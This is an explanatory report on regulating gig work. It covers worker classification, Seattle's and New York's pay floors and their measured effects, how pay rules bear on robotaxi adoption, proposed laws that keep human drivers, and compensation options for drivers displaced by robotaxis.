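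States can be stricter than the federal government. New Jersey uses a three-part test similar to California's, but a firm there can meet the second condition by showing that the work happens outside its place of business. In 2025 the state proposed treating a ride-hailing driver's car as the company's place of business, which would make the driver an employee, according to News From The States. New Jersey has long argued that ride-hailing companies owe payroll taxes for unemployment insurance, and in 2022 Uber paid $100 million to settle claims of more than $600 million.

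The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member countries until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Courts and authorities must presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. California's presumption is stronger because it applies without any evidence of control. Each EU country uses its own definition of employment, so drivers who do the same work for the same app may have a different status in different countries. The directive also requires a human, rather than software, to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

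The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Delegates passed the treaty, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). It covers pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers. Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency, notes that it applies to both employees and the self-employed. It binds only the countries that ratify it.

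### Seattle's minimum pay for deliveries

Some cities leave couriers as contractors and regulate their pay instead. Since 13 January 2024, delivery apps in Seattle have had to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that is more. Tips don't count towards the minimum. A 20-minute, three-mile delivery therefore pays at least $11.02.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) uses Gridwise's records to compare couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, from about six months before the change to about six months after. Its main results cover nearly 1,300 people who had been making more than about 20 deliveries a month.

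| | Seattle couriers before the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and adjustments per delivery | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | about −26% |
| Wait between deliveries | 6 to 7 minutes | about +5 minutes |
| Monthly earnings | $1,072 | about zero |

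Pay per delivery rose by 34%, but couriers made about 26% fewer deliveries, so the two changes almost cancelled out (1.34 × 0.74 = 0.99). Couriers earned more in the first month, before the number of deliveries fell. After that, their monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the law.

The apps' response partly explains this. DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and deliveries fell. Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped customers from tipping at checkout, and tips fell most on those two apps. An and colleagues suggest that the companies may have done this partly to turn couriers against the law. If so, tips could recover once the companies accept that the law is permanent.

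Couriers who started after the law took effect also took some of the work, and within three months they were making most of Seattle's deliveries. In the rest of the state, established couriers still made twice as many deliveries as newcomers. Anyone can sign up for a delivery app, so when pay per delivery rises, more people join until longer waits between deliveries bring hourly earnings back down. The reverse happened in the earlier robotaxi example, where drivers left until hourly pay recovered.

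Couriers don't seem to have gained free time either. The study found no clear fall in the hours they spent on the apps, though the estimate is imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, couriers spent a smaller share of their time on paid deliveries and drove about a quarter of a mile further between deliveries.

A minimum wage affects employees differently from gig workers. An employer who has to pay more may hire fewer people, but those with jobs still earn more per hour. On an app, everyone who logs on shares the smaller amount of work. When Seattle raised its ordinary minimum wage, employers cut hours, but this offset only part of the gain in pay, according to earlier research cited by An and colleagues.

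The city's own figures look better for couriers. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research* covers 92,801 workers, using records from the five largest companies for the law's first 18 months. Couriers averaged $15.98 per hour online after expenses and before tips, compared with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the law. Deliveries grew by 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

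These records begin after the law took effect, so they can't show the initial fall in deliveries. Comparing hourly pay also overstates the gain if it leaves out tips, which made up as much as 48.8% of couriers' earnings before the law and only about 14% afterwards. But the city's data cover everyone, while Gridwise's cover only around a tenth of platform drivers, mostly those who work a lot. An and colleagues found that people who delivered only occasionally may have gained slightly, although the difference could be due to chance.

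### Pay floors that count waiting time

New York City's minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers accounts for the time they spend waiting. Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2019), in *Regulating TNCs*, describe the original formula, which set a minimum for each trip of 63.1 cents a mile plus 28.7 cents a minute, divided by the company's utilisation, the share of time its drivers are busy. A 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles comes to $13.34 before the division. The minimum is $23 if drivers are busy 58% of the time and about $19 if they are busy 70% of the time, so the company pays less per trip when it keeps drivers busier, while their hourly earnings stay the same. Chilean legislators considered paying drivers directly for waiting through an "idle wage", which *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms* (2024) analyses.

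A pay floor can even increase the number of drivers if the platform has been holding pay down. Suppose a platform has 100 drivers at $20 an hour and would have to offer $21 to attract ten more. It would have to pay all 110 the higher rate, so its total pay would rise by $310 an hour, from $2,000 to $2,310, or $31 per extra driver. If each extra driver brings in $28, the platform won't take them on. If the law sets a floor of $21, the platform has to pay the first 100 that rate anyway, so each extra driver costs only $21 and the platform takes them on.

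Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to New York. In their model, raising drivers' pay before expenses from $22.60 to $27.86 an hour increases the numbers of drivers and rides by nearly a quarter and cuts the platform's profit by 10.5%. A cap on the number of drivers lowers their pay, because the platform needs only those willing to work for the lowest pay. The main results assume a single platform, so they probably overstate its power over pay in a city where drivers can switch between Uber and Lyft.

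Platforms can also respond to a pay floor by blocking some drivers from logging on. Ghasemi and colleagues report that Uber and Lyft did this in New York, and they simulated the effect in Amsterdam with two competing platforms, 200 potential drivers and 2,000 travellers. The table shows the results for a floor 20% above what drivers could earn elsewhere.

| | Drivers | Hourly income | Passengers | Platform's daily profit or loss |
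|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 85 | €12.50 | 866 | €222 |
| Floor, anyone can log on | 175 | €14.20 | 819 | −€2,400 |
| Floor, platform limits access | 65 | €15.30 | 630 | −€172 |

When the simulated platforms limit access, the remaining drivers earn 22% more per hour than they would without a pay floor, but there are 20 fewer of them, and all drivers together earn about 6% less. The platforms keep the people who drive most often, which would exclude many people who have just lost a payroll job and want to drive for a few months.

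In Seattle, by contrast, newcomers can still get in, but they reduce everyone's earnings. A minimum hourly rate can raise drivers' earnings if the platform limits how many can work. An and colleagues similarly conclude that a minimum rate per task raises earnings only if something restricts entry and customers don't cut their orders too much. Restricting entry, however, takes away some of the flexibility that attracts people to gig work.

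### Do pay rules speed up automation?

Nobody has yet measured whether a gig pay rule led a company to automate, but a rule could do so even if it barely raises workers' earnings. A company choosing between a courier and a delivery robot compares the cost per delivery. In Seattle, average base pay per delivery rose from $5.37 before the law to $12.52 afterwards, while couriers' monthly earnings hardly changed. A robot costing $10 a delivery would have been too expensive in 2023 but worth buying in 2024.

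Li and colleagues calculated that an operator paying New York's pay floor would break even on a robotaxi costing about $55,000 a year, which is what a driver and car would cost for 2,000 hours. At the earlier pay of $22.60 an hour, the same calculation gives about $45,000. The floor therefore lets an operator spend about $10,000 more a year on each robotaxi and still break even. Each Waymo car does the work of about 1.7 full-time drivers, so the difference for Waymo would be closer to $17,000.

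So far, where robotaxis operate seems to have depended more on legal permission than on drivers' pay. Waymo carries passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, which have no pay floor like New York's. New York has one of the country's strictest pay floors for drivers but no commercial driverless service, because state law doesn't allow it.

Cheap labour can also delay automation. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, argues that where platform workers cost very little, the savings from AI often don't justify its initial cost and the risk of errors. If so, low pay protects some gig jobs for a while, and a rule that raises pay would weaken that protection.

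### Laws that keep human drivers

Some unions and legislators want to limit robotaxis directly. In August 2026 the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to go to displaced drivers. It also wants the city to ban robotaxi pickups at the airport, and has suggested a cap on the number of robotaxis and more data reporting. Axios reports that some of these measures need state action and that Georgia law broadly permits driverless vehicles.

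A per-trip fee on robotaxis works against the effect of a pay rule because it makes robotaxis more expensive. At two trips an hour, a $1 fee adds $2 to a robotaxi's hourly cost. In the example at the start of this section, that would delay the platform's switch to robotaxis by a year.

Uber has proposed a stronger limit in New Jersey. Its lobbyists want any robotaxi operator to use human drivers for at least 85% of rides during a three-year pilot, according to HRD's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*. For each car making 133 trips a week, Waymo would need about 750 human-driven trips, or more than nine full-time drivers. Waymo has no drivers of its own, so it would need to recruit them or offer its cars through a company that has them.

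Uber already has the drivers, and HRD reports that robotaxis make up less than 0.5% of its trips. If the same rule applied everywhere, Uber could increase that share thirtyfold before reaching the limit. Greg Rogers of The Innovation Majority, a think tank, called the plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which a company gets regulators to write rules in its favour.

Uber's arguments may be right despite its commercial interest. Its policy chief, Javi Correoso, told a council hearing in Washington, D.C., that one driverless car displaces roughly four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. That is consistent with Waymo's figures if each driver works about 17 hours a week. Uber also argues that a market with only robotaxis would give Waymo a monopoly, and that people will still need human drivers at busy times and outside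 the areas robotaxis serve.

In a policy paper described in Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026), Uber accepts that robotaxis will displace some drivers and calls for a long period in which robotaxis and human drivers share its platform. Uber earns a commission on Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta but not in San Francisco, so a law that brought Waymo onto shared platforms would protect Uber's income as well as its drivers'.

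Waymo argues that such rules are unnecessary because its cars already operate alongside Uber and Lyft drivers in several cities. It wants a faster route to fully driverless service. It spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June, over twice as much as a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026).

Some unions have found Uber a useful ally. Manny Pastreich, president of 32BJ SEIU, a service workers' union in New York, said that pressure from the union and Uber had helped delay robotaxis, but that the union wasn't relying on Uber's support. In Massachusetts, which doesn't allow fully driverless commercial service, the App Drivers Union cites falling pay in California as a reason for caution, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence of falling pay is strongest in Los Angeles.

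Other bills would require a person in the car. A New Jersey bill sponsored by state senator Andrew Zwicker would create a three-year pilot during which someone would have to sit in the driver's seat (Queally, June 2026, *Driverless cars in New Jersey?*). Waymo's Matt Walsh testified that this would keep the company out of the state for three years.

Electrek describes a version that is easier to meet. Operators could remove the driver after 50,000 miles of supervised testing in the state, if the car has cameras plus two other kinds of sensor and the state approves. Twenty test cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 25 days, so this version would protect few driving jobs.

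Zwicker says the bill is about safety rather than any one company. The bill's requirements resemble those recommended by SAVE-US, a non-profit that wants tighter oversight of driverless cars. Tesla, whose cars rely on cameras, is campaigning against it, arguing that human error contributes to most serious crashes and that delay will therefore lead to more deaths. That argument depends on how safe Tesla's own system is, which supervised testing would help establish.

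Trucks raise the same issue. California's legislature passed a bill to require a safety operator on board every driverless vehicle over 10,001 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A U.S. House bill, H.R. 4661, would override state laws that require drivers in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026). The Senate had no counterpart bill in February.

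Uber's 85% rule would keep gig drivers in their own cars, while a law requiring a person on board would probably create payroll jobs, for the same reasons that apply to depot work. The displaced gig drivers wouldn't necessarily get those jobs, and an operator that has to pay someone in every car has little reason to offer the service.

### Support for drivers who lose work

Where robotaxis operate, most displaced drivers can't claim unemployment insurance. The table gives rough values for four kinds of help that a driver might receive if she loses all her trips. It assumes she worked 30 hours a week, took in $720 a week and kept $360 of it after car costs.

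| Support | What she might get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance at half her net income | $4,680 over six months | Usually requires employee status or a new law |
| Robotaxi fee of 50 cents to $1 a ride | $1,560 to $3,120 for each year robotaxis do her trips | Pays little in the first year |
| Portable account with 4% of her gross pay | About $1,500 for each year she has driven | New drivers have saved almost nothing |
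| Priority for depot jobs | A full-time wage | Very few jobs |

A portable account belongs to the worker and stays with her when she changes apps, and each platform pays in a share of what she earns. Such accounts usually help pay for health cover, time off or retirement. They would help a displaced driver only if she could withdraw the money when she lost trips. Contributions also shrink as robotaxis take her work, so the account grows most slowly when she is most likely to need it.

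A fee on robotaxi rides raises more money as robotaxis spread and the harm to drivers grows, but it covers only a small part of that harm. The driver's 3,120 yearly trips would raise at most $3,120, compared with the $18,720 she used to keep. Liza Ramsey of the Atlanta union wants the fund to pay for job training and grants. The fund would also need a rule for deciding who counts as displaced, since Uber and Lyft have records of when drivers' trips fell but not of why.

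Waymo has offered to create a $20 million support fund for displaced drivers. That is about $2,400 for each of the roughly 8,300 drivers whose work its cars now do. The sum is fixed, so unlike a fee, it wouldn't grow as Waymo does.

Hiring priority is worth the most to the people who get it, but in Nashville it might help only about 7 drivers for every 100 that robotaxis replace. A city could make such priority a condition of opening a depot, but it could not increase the number of workers the depot needs.

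Uber is also trying to protect existing drivers by recruiting fewer new ones in Austin and Atlanta. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says drivers there are earning more, which the Atlanta union disputes. The Seattle study suggests that limiting new entrants could help existing drivers. Uber loses little by doing this, since robotaxis already do some of the work, but it leaves fewer openings for people who have just lost a payroll job.
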